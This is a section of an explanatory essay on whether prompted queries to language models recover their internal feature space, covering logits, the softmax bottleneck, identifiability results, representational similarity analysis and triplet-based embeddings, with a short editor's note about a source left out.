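# Can prompted queries read out a language model's learned feature space?

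## What is being claimed, and how answers become a space

Large language models are neural networks that take in text and compute how probable each possible next word is. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers have recently begun to study them with methods from psychology. They ask a model the same questions about many items, collect the answers in a table, and use the table to compute a space in which similar items lie close together. A hammer usually lies near a saw, for example, and a snake near a lizard. Researchers disagree about what the space represents. It may show how the model learned to organise concepts during training, its shape may come from the questions and the analysis, or the model may construct it only when it is asked the questions.

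In a prompted query, researchers give a language model a question or instruction and record its answer, or the probabilities of the possible answers, as a measurement. The extracted structure consists of the similarities, clusters and dimensions they compute from the answers. The term leaves open what these reflect.

### From text to probabilities

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, follow a piece of text through a model. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. At this point the vector for "bank" doesn't depend on the surrounding words. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately.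 Both components add their output to the vector that entered the layer.

These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. There is one for every token at every layer, and "bank" has different activations in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. A word therefore has no single vector representation until a researcher picks a layer and a context.

After the last layer the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a logit, a raw score for that token as the next one, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, write the two steps in one line:

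p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the final vector for the text x, g(y) is the stored vector for token y, their product is the logit, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. Suppose the text ends in a yes/no question, and the logits are 2 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". If every other token has negligible probability, "Yes" has a probability of about 0.88.

Pretraining sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern its computation. The model predicts the next token, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and this repeats over an enormous amount of text. Nobody programs in the concept of a snake, but Beckmann and Queloz explain why the model still forms internal distinctions. On their account, telling the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge helps predict the words that follow, so training favours that distinction, while one that never helps prediction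 doesn't form.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given "Are snakes alive?", it may well continue with another question, as a quiz sheet would. Developers then train it further on requests with suitable replies, and often on human preferences between replies, to produce an instruction-tuned model, which answers. This further training changes the weights that pretraining set, so the model's answers reflect both kinds of training. Researchers who want thousands of answers in a fixed format have a practical reason to use an instruction-tuned model. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), for instance, questioned eight of them in *From Associations to Activations*.

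### Features and feature space

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, often as a direction in its activation space. For example, if the activations for metal objects extend far along some direction and those for animals do not, that direction is a candidate for a "metal" feature, and an item's projection on it measures how strongly the feature is present. The definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires the direction, or other geometric structure, to be causally relevant, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes behaviour related to the concept.

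The term "feature" has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four different objects called features: single neurons, directions, elements of a dictionary that an auxiliary network learns from the activations, and components of the subnetworks behind a behaviour. Psychologists use the term in a fifth sense, for a property that people list for a concept, such as "has stripes". In a table of answers, a feature in this sense is a column heading, which is not evidence that the model contains a matching direction.

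A feature space is one in which a model places items according to their features, so that similar items are close together. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz, different cats all score high on furriness and pointy ears, so they form a cluster. Researchers who have the activations can build such a space directly. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for 360 words and 32 scales. Each word's vector is the average of its activations over four prompts at a chosen layer. To find the direction for each scale, the method takes ten pairs of antonyms, subtracts one word's vector from its opposite's in each pair, and averages the differences. Even with full access to the activations, researchers must choose the prompts, the layer and the averaging method before they can build the space.

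### From answers to a space

Without the activations, the work starts from a table. The researcher chooses items and questions, puts every question about every item, and writes down each answer as a number. Every item then has a row of numbers, which is a vector, and any two rows have a computable similarity. Four items and three yes/no questions are enough to show it:

| | alive? | metal? | cuts? |
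|---|---|---|---|
| hammer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| saw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| snake | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| lizard | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, the dot product of two rows divided by the product of their lengths. Hammer and saw share one "yes", and their lengths are 1 and √2, so their cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Snake and lizard have identical rows, so their cosine is 1. No tool shares a "yes" with any animal, so the cosine between a tool and an animal is 0.

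The last step reduces the number of dimensions. One common procedure, classical multidimensional scaling, finds a few coordinates that reproduce a table of distances as closely as possible. With one minus the cosine as the distance, it places hammer and saw at 0.49 on the first axis and snake and lizard at −0.49. The second axis separates hammer and saw by about 0.29 but leaves snake and lizard at the same point, because none of the three questions distinguishes them ("has legs?" would). The procedure doesn't label the axes. In this table, the living things are exactly the things that aren't metal, so the answers can't show whether the first axis should be called "alive" or "metal".

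Real tables are much the same but larger. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, used 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, including the four words above. They had GPT-3 list the properties of each item five times, which produced 580 distinct properties. They then asked it about every combination of item and property, 17,400 questions in all, in the form "In one word, Yes/No: Are alligators ectothermic?" They used cosine distances and multidimensional scaling to turn the answers into a three-dimensional space. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) applies the method on a larger scale, after testing several models on 6,122 concept–property pairs on which all the human participants had agreed.

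Engineers use the same construction to represent whole texts. In QA-Emb, the method from *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024), each number in a text's vector is a model's answer to one question about the text. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) uses the example "Apple is a technology company." Asking whether this sentence is about AI, sports or food gives the vector [1, 0, 0]. The entries are often set by a threshold. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) enters a 1 when the predicted probability of "yes" exceeds the threshold and a 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.52 both become 1, so the difference in confidence is lost. Engineers who only want a useful, readable vector don't need to care where its structure comes from.

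The cells can also hold counts, with cues as rows and responses as columns. Schiekiera and colleagues collected such counts with two tasks. In forced choice, they showed the model a cue word with 16 candidates and had it pick the two most related, using 313 lists per cue so that each of the other 4,999 nouns in their vocabulary appeared once. In free association, the model produced five words of its own for each cue, in 126 runs. After a correction for responses that are frequent across all cues, the cosine between two rows again measures similarity. Other researchers collect triplet judgments (which of three items is the odd one out, or which of two is closer to a third) and fit dimensions to the choices. The columns of a yes/no table are properties worded in advance, but dimensions derived from choices or associations have no labels, so the researcher has to interpret them afterwards.

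### Three claims in one phrase

The statement that queries "read out" a model's learned feature space combines three claims. The first is that the model has such a space, an arrangement of concepts such as hammer, saw and snake that stays the same from one occasion to the next, whether or not anyone asks about it. The second is that the model's answers follow this arrangement closely enough for a researcher to reconstruct it. The third is that the arrangement comes from pretraining rather than from instruction tuning or the prompt.

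Each claim can fail while another holds. A model could have a well-ordered space and still answer out of a habit of saying "yes". It could answer from a stable space that only instruction tuning had installed. It could also fill in the table correctly without any such space. Beckmann and Queloz cite the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary system that imitates intelligence by looking up memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. A Blockhead with the right twelve entries would produce the table above, with the same cosines and axes. This is an implausible account of language models, and Beckmann and Queloz argue at length against it, but a sensible map computed from answers still cannot establish by itself that such a space exists.

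Recovery can also be weaker or stronger. In the weakest sense, the answers contain some information about the activations, so one can use the table to predict, better than by chance, whether two words lie close together inside the model. A stronger result would be that the whole pattern of distances between words matches across the two spaces. The strongest would be that individual dimensions match, so that an axis of the extracted structure, such as "alive", corresponds to a direction that the model itself uses.

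Two spaces can match in their distances without matching in their dimensions. Rotating the four-word space by 45 degrees in the plane of "alive" and "metal" moves snake from (1, 0, 0) to (0.71, 0.71, 0), hammer from (0, 1, 0) to (−0.71, 0.71, 0), and saw from (0, 1, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71, 1). Every cosine stays the same, but two of the three axes no longer correspond to any of the questions. The problem remains even with access to the activations. Liu and colleagues derive, under assumptions about how concepts generate text, that a model's representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of many concepts. Many ways of undoing this mixture fit equally well, and to narrow them down, Liu and colleagues have to assume also that only a few concepts are active at a time.

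### Comparing two spaces

To test recovery, a researcher has to compare a space built from answers with a space built from activations, but their coordinates do not correspond. The table above has three columns, while the hidden states in the study by Schiekiera and colleagues have between 3,072 and 5,120 entries. Neuroscientists had the same problem when comparing brain activity with computational models. In 2008, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) to solve it. RSA computes the pairwise similarities within each space and compares the two resulting lists. *Representational geometry* explains that this removes the need to work out which unit in one system matches which unit in the other.

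For n items there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. With S_A(i, j) for the similarity of items i and j in space A, and S_B(i, j) for their similarity in space B,

RSA(A, B) = corr( S_A(i, j), S_B(i, j) ), taken over all pairs with i < j.

Many authors use dissimilarities instead of similarities and arrange them in a square matrix with zeros on the diagonal, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes. If dissimilarity is one minus similarity in both spaces, the correlation is the same. The correlation may be Pearson's, as in the study by Schiekiera and colleagues, or Spearman's, which uses only the rank order of the pairs, as in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

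For the four words there are six pairs. The right-hand column holds invented values for what the activations might give:

| Pair | Cosine from answers | Cosine from activations (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| hammer–saw | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| hammer–snake | 0 | 0.2 |
| hammer–lizard | 0 | 0.1 |
| saw–snake | 0 | 0.3 |
| saw–lizard | 0 | 0.1 |
| snake–lizard | 1 | 0.7 |

Pearson's correlation between the two columns is 0.92. Spearman's is 0.79, because the two most similar pairs are in opposite order in the two columns and the other four are tied in the answers.

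RSA is insensitive to rotation, scale and causal role, partly by design. Because rotation doesn't affect it, as *NeuroLens* (2026) points out for recordings of neural activity, RSA can support the claim that two spaces have matching distances, but not, on its own, that they have matching dimensions. Rescaling doesn't affect the result either. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves the cosines unchanged, and squeezing the right-hand column into the range from 0.91 to 0.98 would leave Pearson's correlation at 0.92. Two spaces can also correlate even if the model never uses one to produce the other, which Schiekiera and colleagues list among the limits of their own analysis.

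High RSA scores also need careful interpretation, because when the items fall into two very different groups, a single coarse division can account for most of the score. If we replace the three questions with two cruder ones, "is it a tool?" and "is it an animal?", pairs within a group have a cosine of 1 and pairs across groups have a cosine of 0. The correlation with the same invented activations rises to 0.97, even though the answers no longer distinguish a hammer from a saw.

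### Three views

According to the read-out view, extracted structure reflects a feature space that the model learned in pretraining and that exists before anyone queries it. Different questions and answer formats are then different instruments for measuring the same space, each with its own noise, and their results should agree on its main structure. Schiekiera and colleagues come close to this position when they describe forced choice as a "black-box readout of internal semantic geometry", though that phrase implies only that the geometry exists and can be recovered, and doesn't specify where it came from.

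The artefact view holds that the structure comes from the procedure. Researchers decide which items and questions enter the table, the answer format makes some replies likelier than others, and the analysis will turn any table, even a random one, into a map with distances and axes. Psychologists call part of this method variance, the variation in answers that comes from how a question is asked rather than what it asks about. A defender of the view can grant that the model has learned that snakes are alive and still object to treating the arrangement of the answers as the model's own. Schiekiera and colleagues concede a limited version of this point, noting that forced-choice results depend on the size and shuffling of the candidate lists.

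On the context-formed view, the structure is real inside the model but temporary, because the prompt forms it. Attention mixes each word's vector with those of the text before it, so a question about cutting could arrange hammer, saw and snake in one way and a question about where things are found could arrange them in another. Suresh and colleagues state this view in their conclusion, where they say that a language model may have no coherent conceptual "core" and may organise its internal representations quite differently when the instruction changes. If that is right, answers should agree with activations recorded under the same prompt, as the read-out view also predicts. The two views make different predictions only when the activations are recorded under a different prompt.

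## The case that queries read out a learned space

Supporters of the read-out view can argue mathematically that a large enough table of logits must carry the arrangement of the model's internal vectors in some form. They can also argue from the model's behaviour when it answers in words. If a few dozen dimensions that people can name are enough to summarise millions of its judgments, a stable space inside the model would explain why.

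### Why a table of logits has limited rank

In the softmax formula above, now with φ and ψ for f and g, the logit of a token y after a text h is φ(h)·ψ(y), the product of the text's final vector and the token's stored vector. Suppose a researcher feeds in n texts and records the logits of all the tokens after each one. Every entry in the table is a dot product, so the whole table is a product of two matrices:

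L = ΦΨᵀ

Φ has a row for each text, and Ψ has a row for each token. Both have d columns, where d is the model's width (the number of entries in its final vector).

The rank of a table is the number of rows needed to build all the others as weighted sums, and a product of this kind has rank at most d. If a model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the researcher records 100,000 texts, then 4,096 well-chosen rows are enough to reconstruct the rest. In a table of the same size filled with unrelated numbers, no row would be a weighted sum of the others.

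Researchers often have log-probabilities instead of logits. The two differ by a constant in each row, because softmax divides every entry in a row by the same sum. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, remove the constant by subtracting each row's average over the vocabulary. The limit on rank, known as the softmax bottleneck, applies to essentially all modern language models, and researchers have used it to recover the dimensions of output layers from commercial interfaces.

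Φ is the model's last-layer representation of the texts, while L consists entirely of its outputs. If factoring L recovered Φ, querying the model would be a way to read its activations, which makes the factorization attractive as support for the read-out view.

Factoring gives back Φ only up to an invertible linear map. Take any invertible d × d matrix M, replace every φ(h) with Mφ(h), and replace every ψ(y) with M⁻ᵀψ(y), where M⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of M. The two changes cancel:

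(Mφ)·(M⁻ᵀψ) = φᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀψ = φ·ψ

Every logit, and so every probability, stays the same.

### Same outputs, different distances

Two invented models with two-dimensional final vectors show how much this matters. Both have a vocabulary of three tokens, "sharp", "metal" and "old". In model A, the token vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Transforming model A by the map M, with rows (4, 2) and (0, 1), gives model B, whose token vectors are (0.25, −0.5), (0, 1) and (0, 0).

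| Text | Vector in A | Vector in B | Logit of "sharp" | Logit of "metal" | Logit of "old" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hammer is | (0, 2) | (4, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A saw is | (1, 2) | (8, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A thorn is | (2, 0) | (8, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both models produce the same logits. For example, model B's logit for "sharp" after "A saw is" is 8 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. After that text, both models give "metal" a probability of 0.67, "sharp" 0.24 and "old" 0.09, and no query can distinguish the two models.

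Their internal distances are quite different. The saw's nearest neighbour is the hammer in model A (1 away, with the thorn 2.24 away) but the thorn in model B (2 away, with the hammer 4 away). The cosine between hammer and thorn is 0 in model A and 0.89 in model B. Although the two models behave identically, an RSA on the three distances gives a correlation of −0.02 between them. The dimensions also differ, since the first coordinate is sharpness alone in model A but four times the sharpness plus twice the metal in model B.

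A defender of the read-out view can reply that the rows of the logit table, and so the distances between them, are the same for both models. These distances weight each internal direction by its effect on the predicted tokens, and they are a well-defined fact about the model's behaviour. In the example, they match the distances in model A because A's two non-zero token vectors are perpendicular and equally long. This reply supports the claim that queries read out a space of outputs, but it gives no way to calculate from that space how far apart the activations are.

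### When outputs fix the internal vectors

The example shows that at least this much freedom remains, and identifiability theorems settle whether there is more. A quantity is identifiable if it must be the same in any two models that produce the same probabilities, perhaps up to a stated transformation. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) restates a result that Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021. Suppose two models have the same width and assign exactly the same probability to every next token after every text. If one of them also satisfies a diversity condition, an invertible linear map takes its final vectors to the other's.

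The diversity condition requires that the final vectors, taken over all texts, span all d dimensions of the space. The token vectors must also span the space after subtracting a reference token's vector from each. Model A satisfies both requirements. The final vectors (0, 2) and (2, 0) span the plane, and so do (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the tokens, with "old" as the reference. Any other two-dimensional model with the same outputs is therefore a linear transformation of model A.

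Marconato and colleagues drop the diversity condition and the requirement of equal width. Their theorem covers only the effective part of each final vector, meaning the part that can affect a dot product with some token vector. Two models have identical outputs exactly when an invertible linear map relates their effective parts and a matching map relates their token vectors. Models with identical outputs therefore have the same number of effective dimensions, whatever their widths, so the output probabilities determine that number.

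A model's outputs don't constrain the values outside the effective part. If we add a third coordinate to model A, set it to zero in every token vector, and make it 7 for the hammer, −30 for the saw and 0 for the thorn, the outputs don't change, so no set of next-token probabilities could reveal the new numbers. A model might carry information there that never affects its next word.

Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that real models may not fully meet the theorems' conditions. Two separately trained models would have the same outputs if both reached the best possible fit and had enough capacity to represent the distribution of their training text exactly. A model of fixed width may not have that capacity. An exact fit may even be impossible at any width, because softmax gives every sequence of tokens some probability, while many sequences never occur in real text. The theorems also assume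 a shared vocabulary, but models from different developers usually split text in different ways. For reading out a single model, the restriction to the last layer matters more. The theorems cover only the last-layer vector that is multiplied by the token vectors, not the activations in earlier layers.

Under the diversity condition, an invertible linear map relates the vectors of equivalent models. If one text's vector is halfway between two others in one model, it is halfway between them in every equivalent model. If a flat boundary separates texts about tools from texts about animals in one model, some flat boundary separates them in the others too. But the map can change lengths, angles and nearest neighbours. A defender of the read-out view can therefore claim that outputs determine which properties can be read linearly from the final vectors, but not that they determine how similar the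 items are inside the model.

### Questions as linear readings

So far the argument has treated texts as unstructured strings. A prompted query has parts: an item or passage, a question about it, and a reply. Marconato and colleagues analyse exactly this form. Write s for the passage, q for the question and s⌢q for the two joined together. A model represents the question linearly if the part of its final vector that matters for the reply is a fixed linear function of the final vector it had before the question arrived:

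φ(s⌢q) = A_q φ(s) + a_q, in the directions relevant to the reply

The matrix A_q and the vector a_q may depend on the question but must be the same for every passage. Take the question "Is the text written in English?" and the replies "yes" and "no". Subtracting one logit from the other gives the log-odds of "yes":

log [p(yes | s⌢q) / p(no | s⌢q)] = w_q·φ(s) + b_q

Here w_q = A_qᵀ(ψ(yes) − ψ(no)) and b_q is a constant, so the log-odds are a projection of the earlier vector φ(s) onto a direction that depends on the question, plus an offset.

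This is the most exact version of the read-out view. A researcher who asks many such questions about many passages gets a table of log-odds in which each row is a linear image of one passage's vector. If the question directions w_q span the whole space, the table determines φ(s) up to an invertible linear map. The questions would then be measuring a vector that existed before anyone asked them.

The architecture does not guarantee this property. When a model processes the question, its attention components can draw on every token of the passage at every layer, so the result need not be a linear function, or any function, of the single vector φ(s). Marconato and colleagues cite Hernandez and colleagues (2024), who found evidence that hidden layers in language models do have this property for some relations. Their own contribution is to show that if a model represents a question linearly, and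 the relevant directions lie within the effective part of its vectors, then every model with the same outputs also represents that question linearly. The property therefore belongs to all the equivalent models or to none, which explains the paper's title. A supporter of the context-formed view can accept all of this and still doubt that the property holds for the questions researchers ask.

### From the next token to whole continuations

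The softmax bottleneck restricts the possible next-token distributions after a text, but each question added to the text creates a new final vector. Golowich, Liu and Shetty ask whether a similar restriction holds over longer stretches of text. They divide text into a history h, which is the beginning, and a future f, which is a possible continuation. Their extended logit matrix has a row for each history and a column for each pair of a future f and a token z. Each entry is the centred logit of z after h followed by f.

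A table of prompted queries fits this scheme if each prompt introduces the item before asking about it. The history is then a text that introduces the item (a hammer, for example), the future is a question about it, and the token is "Yes" or "No". Suresh and colleagues put the item inside the question, as in "Are alligators ectothermic?", so their table isn't strictly part of the extended matrix.

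The extended matrix could have a very high rank. Golowich and colleagues give the extreme case of a model with a width of 1, whose final vector is a single number. Its ordinary logit table has rank 1, but the model may assign an arbitrary number to each combination of history and future. With two histories and two futures, the rows could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives a rank of 2. With a thousand of each, the rank can reach a thousand. The output layer therefore does not guarantee that the extended matrix has low rank, so finding low rank would be a discovery about trained models.

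To measure the rank, Golowich and colleagues cut histories and futures of up to 200 characters from several datasets, including Wikipedia text, scientific papers, computer code and mathematics. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the full matrix would have had about ten trillion entries, so for each future they kept only the 50 tokens most likely to follow it under the model. Keeping 200 tokens, or 50 chosen at random, gave similar results. They tested OLMo-1b and OLMo-7b, open models with about one and seven billion parameters, and small versions of Llama, Gemma and Mamba. Mamba is a state-space model, a different architecture from the transformers described above.

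Large matrices of real measurements are never exactly low rank, so the study examined their singular values. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one layers, and the singular values are the layers' sizes in descending order. Keeping the r largest layers gives the best rank-r approximation. If the sizes fall quickly, a few layers reproduce nearly the whole matrix. In the trained models, the i-th singular value was roughly C·i^(−α), a power law with exponent α. The exponent was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b on Wikipedia text and slightly above one half for most of the trained models. For untrained OLMo-1b, it was about 0.374.

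### Why one half is the threshold

The error of an approximation depends on the squares of the singular values left out, which fall as i^(−2α). When α is above one half, 2α is above 1, so the sum of the squares stays finite however many terms it has. For any given accuracy, a fixed rank is then enough, however large the matrix. When α is below one half, the sum grows without bound as the matrix grows, and a good approximation needs a rank proportional to the matrix's size. Golowich and colleagues care about the difference because the number of possible histories and futures grows exponentially with their length, and a rank proportional to that number would give no compression.

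If the singular values followed the two power laws exactly, an approximation of rank 500 would leave out these shares of the matrix's total squared size:

| Number of singular values | α = 0.536 (trained OLMo-7b) | α = 0.374 (untrained OLMo-1b) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 24% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 40% | 88% |
| unlimited | 61% | 100% |

The table supports the distinction but also shows how fine it is. With an exponent of 0.536, the error stays bounded, but at a high level, and it falls very slowly as the rank increases. In the unlimited case, reducing the left-out share to one half would require a rank of almost 9,000. Golowich and colleagues expect the same power law to hold for matrices too large to compute, since it hardly changed between submatrices of different sizes. They also note that the fitted exponent tends to decrease slightly as the matrix grows. Even a slight decrease could matter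 for an exponent so close to the threshold, and going from 10,000 histories to all possible ones remains an extrapolation.

Golowich and colleagues also made a second measurement that is easier to interpret. They converted each approximated row back into next-token probabilities and measured their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's own probabilities, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the trained models, the average divergence fell as the rank increased, following a power law that was much the same for matrices with up to sixteen times fewer entries. For the untrained model, the divergence also fell, but without a consistent pattern across matrix sizes.

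The models behind the 0.536 and 0.374 figures differ in size, so comparing them doesn't by itself isolate the effect of training. Checkpoints of a single model avoid this problem. Golowich and colleagues followed OLMo-1b through the first stage of its pretraining, using a fixed set of about 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures. The divergence between the matrix and its low-rank approximation dropped sharply early on, then rose slowly towards its final value. Training therefore produces the low-rank structure early and later makes the outputs somewhat harder to compress. The later rise may come from finer distinctions that don't fit into the first few hundred dimensions, though nobody has shown this. The early drop supports the claim that pretraining creates the structure, but that claim needs separate evidence for the spaces that researchers extract from answers.

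### Nonsense questions and other models

If the approximate low rank came from the particular futures, the artefact view could readily explain it, and the relationships between histories would change with the futures. A relationship here means that one history's row is approximately a weighted sum of others. For the exact case, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) describes a basis of d histories from which one can build the row of any other history.

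Golowich and colleagues tested this by shuffling all the tokens among the futures, which turned them into gibberish. Using the same 10,000 histories, they computed one low-rank approximation with about 5,000 real futures and another with as many shuffled ones, then compared the two column spaces. A matrix's column space contains every pattern over the histories that a weighted sum of its columns can produce. If the matrix is approximately ΦΨᵀ, its column space depends only on Φ and doesn't change when an invertible linear map transforms Φ. They therefore compared exactly the part of Φ that outputs can determine.

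The principal angles between two such spaces are all zero when the spaces coincide and all 90 degrees when they are perpendicular. A large fraction of the measured angles were close to zero, far more than for two random spaces of the same dimension. A weighted sum that held among the histories when real sentences followed them usually also held when gibberish followed them.

This is perhaps the best result for the read-out view. The nonsense futures contain no questions, so their meaning can't have arranged the histories, yet the arrangement is largely the same. But matching column spaces show only that two sets of futures reveal the same histories up to a linear map, and the example of the hammer, the saw and the thorn shows how much distances can change under such a map. Two questionnaires could pass this test and still give the histories different neighbours.

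The result also carried over to other models. The column spaces of every pair of trained models overlapped much more than chance would produce, even when the architectures differed. The untrained model's column space overlapped with the others only slightly more than random spaces would. Golowich and colleagues suggest that this slight excess arises because a network with random weights tends to give similar outputs for two texts that differ in a single token. A small part of any extracted structure may therefore reflect the architecture and the wording of the items rather than learning. The agreement between trained models is what one would expect if they all learned from the regularities of similar text.

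Golowich and colleagues checked informally whether the rows arrange histories by meaning. They found each history's nearest neighbour by the distance between rows, and printed the first ten pairs without selecting them. Most of the pairs share a topic, as the study says. A sentence about an airfield in Nigeria is paired with one about a Canadian air base, a German submarine with a German floatplane, and a chaplain at an Australian school with a member of a Christian association in New Zealand. Some pairs seem to share little beyond the kind of phrase that would come next. A passage on airline deregulation is paired with one on Green parties, and the naming of a place on an Argentine chart with an organisation founded during a plague in Bombay. Such pairs are reasonable because the distance compares predictions rather than concepts.

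### Fitting dimensions to choices

Behavioural methods get much less information from each query. In the odd-one-out version of the triplet task, rejecting the car from a suit, a flamingo and a car means choosing the suit and the flamingo as the most similar pair. Psychologists developed the task for people, and a method called SPoSE (Sparse Positive object Similarity Embedding) turns the choices into dimensions. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) explains how SPoSE works and proposes an improvement.

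SPoSE gives every object i a vector x_i and takes the similarity of two objects to be the dot product S_ij = x_i·x_j. For a triplet of objects i, j and k, the probability of choosing i and j as the most similar pair is

p(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

This is a softmax over three pairs. Suppose there are two dimensions, "tool" and "animal", and the vectors are (1.5, 0) for hammer, (1.2, 0) for saw and (0, 1.5) for snake. Hammer and saw have a similarity of 1.8, and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0. The formula gives hammer and saw a probability of 6.05/8.05, so the snake should be the odd one out about 75% of the time. The fitting procedure adjusts all the vectors to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Only differences between similarities matter, since adding the same amount to all three leaves the probability unchanged.

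Rotation leaves these similarities unchanged, as it did the cosines of the four-word space, so the choices alone can't determine the axes. To determine them, SPoSE forbids negative entries in the vectors and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of all entries, which pushes most of them towards zero. In the example, a rotation by 45 degrees would give some objects a negative coordinate, so the ban on negative entries excludes it. On the resulting axes, each object scores above zero on only a few.

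Muttenthaler and colleagues report that SPoSE produced 49 dimensions when applied to human choices about 1,854 objects. People could label the dimensions coherently. Some were categories, such as food or animate things, and others were functions, materials such as metal or wood, or visual properties such as a coarse pattern. For a typical object, between 6 and 11 dimensions accounted for most of the predictive performance. The inventors of SPoSE suspected that the combination of the two requirements made the dimensions interpretable. The analyst chooses these requirements because they yield readable axes, so the readability of the axes is weak evidence that a mind or a model uses them. The similarities are better supported, because the choices do constrain them.

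The number of dimensions also depends partly on the analyst. Muttenthaler and colleagues criticise SPoSE for using an arbitrary threshold to choose which dimensions to keep and for having no criterion for when to stop fitting. Their alternative, VICE, estimates the uncertainty of each object's value on each dimension and drops any dimension on which five or fewer objects have a value reliably above zero. VICE predicted human choices at least as well as SPoSE, and its dimensions were more reproducible when fitting started from different random values.

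Du and colleagues (2025) extended this research to language models. They collected 4.7 million triplet judgments, derived 66 interpretable dimensions from them, and compared these with human judgments and brain data. The argument for the read-out view is an inference to the best explanation. A set of 1,854 objects allows 1.06 billion different triplets, but a 49-dimensional embedding describes the objects with about 91,000 numbers. If an embedding this small is fitted to some of a model's choices and predicts choices left out of the fitting, the choices are consistent across contexts, because the embedding uses the same vector for a hammer whether it is compared with a saw, a snake or a birthday cake. Always picking the first option, or making up a new similarity for each question, would not produce this consistency.

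How many judgments does it take to rule out a lucky fit? Muttenthaler and colleagues derive a bound. For m objects and d dimensions, with entries rounded to k + 1 possible values, the error on new triplets exceeds the error on the fitted ones by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of judgments n satisfies

n ≥ [m·d·log(k + 1) + log(1/δ)] / (2ε²)

With 1,854 objects, 49 dimensions, seven possible values, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the bound requires about 8.8 million judgments. With 4.7 million judgments, ε is about 0.14. In the datasets that Muttenthaler and colleagues studied, the fitted embeddings beat random guessing by 0.2 to 0.3, so 4.7 million judgments would be enough to rule out pure luck. The bound covers the worst case, and a direct test on held-out triplets usually gives a tighter estimate.

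Agreement with people and with brain recordings would add a different kind of support, because brain recordings don't depend on the model's prompt or answer format. It would count against the simple view that the questions alone create the pattern, but it would not show where in the model the pattern comes from. People write about hammers and saws in similar contexts, so a model trained on their writing can encode the similarity as a fact, just as it encodes the capital of France. The model could then make human-like choices whatever the distances between its activations.

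### From outputs to internal coding

Both arguments run into difficulty in the step from logits to words. The rank argument needs the logits of many tokens after each text, but a worded answer reveals only one token. In the example of the two models, the likeliest word after both "A hammer is" and "A saw is" is "metal", so a researcher who records only the likeliest word gets identical rows for the two tools. Repeated sampling can recover the probabilities of common answers. With a hundred samples, an estimate of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.05. But a token with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever appear, and its logit is as much a part of the table as any other. A triplet answer carries at most 1.6 bits, so 4.7 million of them carry at most about 7.4 million bits. The logits after a single text, for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at 16 bits each, take up 1.6 million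 bits of storage. The identifiability theorems therefore don't apply to tables of worded answers, and the evidence from triplets has to be judged without them.

Even complete logits can yield a compact description of a model's outputs without revealing how the model computes them. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model whose extended matrix has rank at most d, for every division into history and future, is equivalent to a simple machine that keeps a state of d numbers, multiplies it by a fixed matrix for each new token, and applies softmax to get the next probabilities. They also prove that an algorithm with access to the logits can learn a machine with nearly the same behaviour in a feasible number of queries. A transformer with these outputs would still compute them through attention and many layers, and its activations need not contain the machine's state in a recognisable form. Trained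 models also satisfy the rank condition only approximately, and Golowich and colleagues leave the extension of their theorems to that case open.

An embedding of choices is guaranteed to describe a network's activations only when the choices are computed from those activations. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* computes choices this way for a neural network that can't answer questions. It takes the network's activations for three objects at the second-to-last layer, computes the three dot products and counts the pair with the largest one as the network's choice, for twenty million choices in total. When a language model answers in words, experiments have to test whether its choices reflect its activations, as Schiekiera and colleagues did by comparing forced-choice answers with hidden states.

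---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use S4, the paper by Du and colleagues, because it is a copy from another address. According to the researcher's note, the journal's page was refused as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it under another address.

The section gives only the facts about that study from your brief. It leaves out the results of the comparisons with human judgments and brain data, and whether the models' own activations were compared. If you clear the source, these can go after the sentence that introduces the study.

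## The case that the procedure produces the structure

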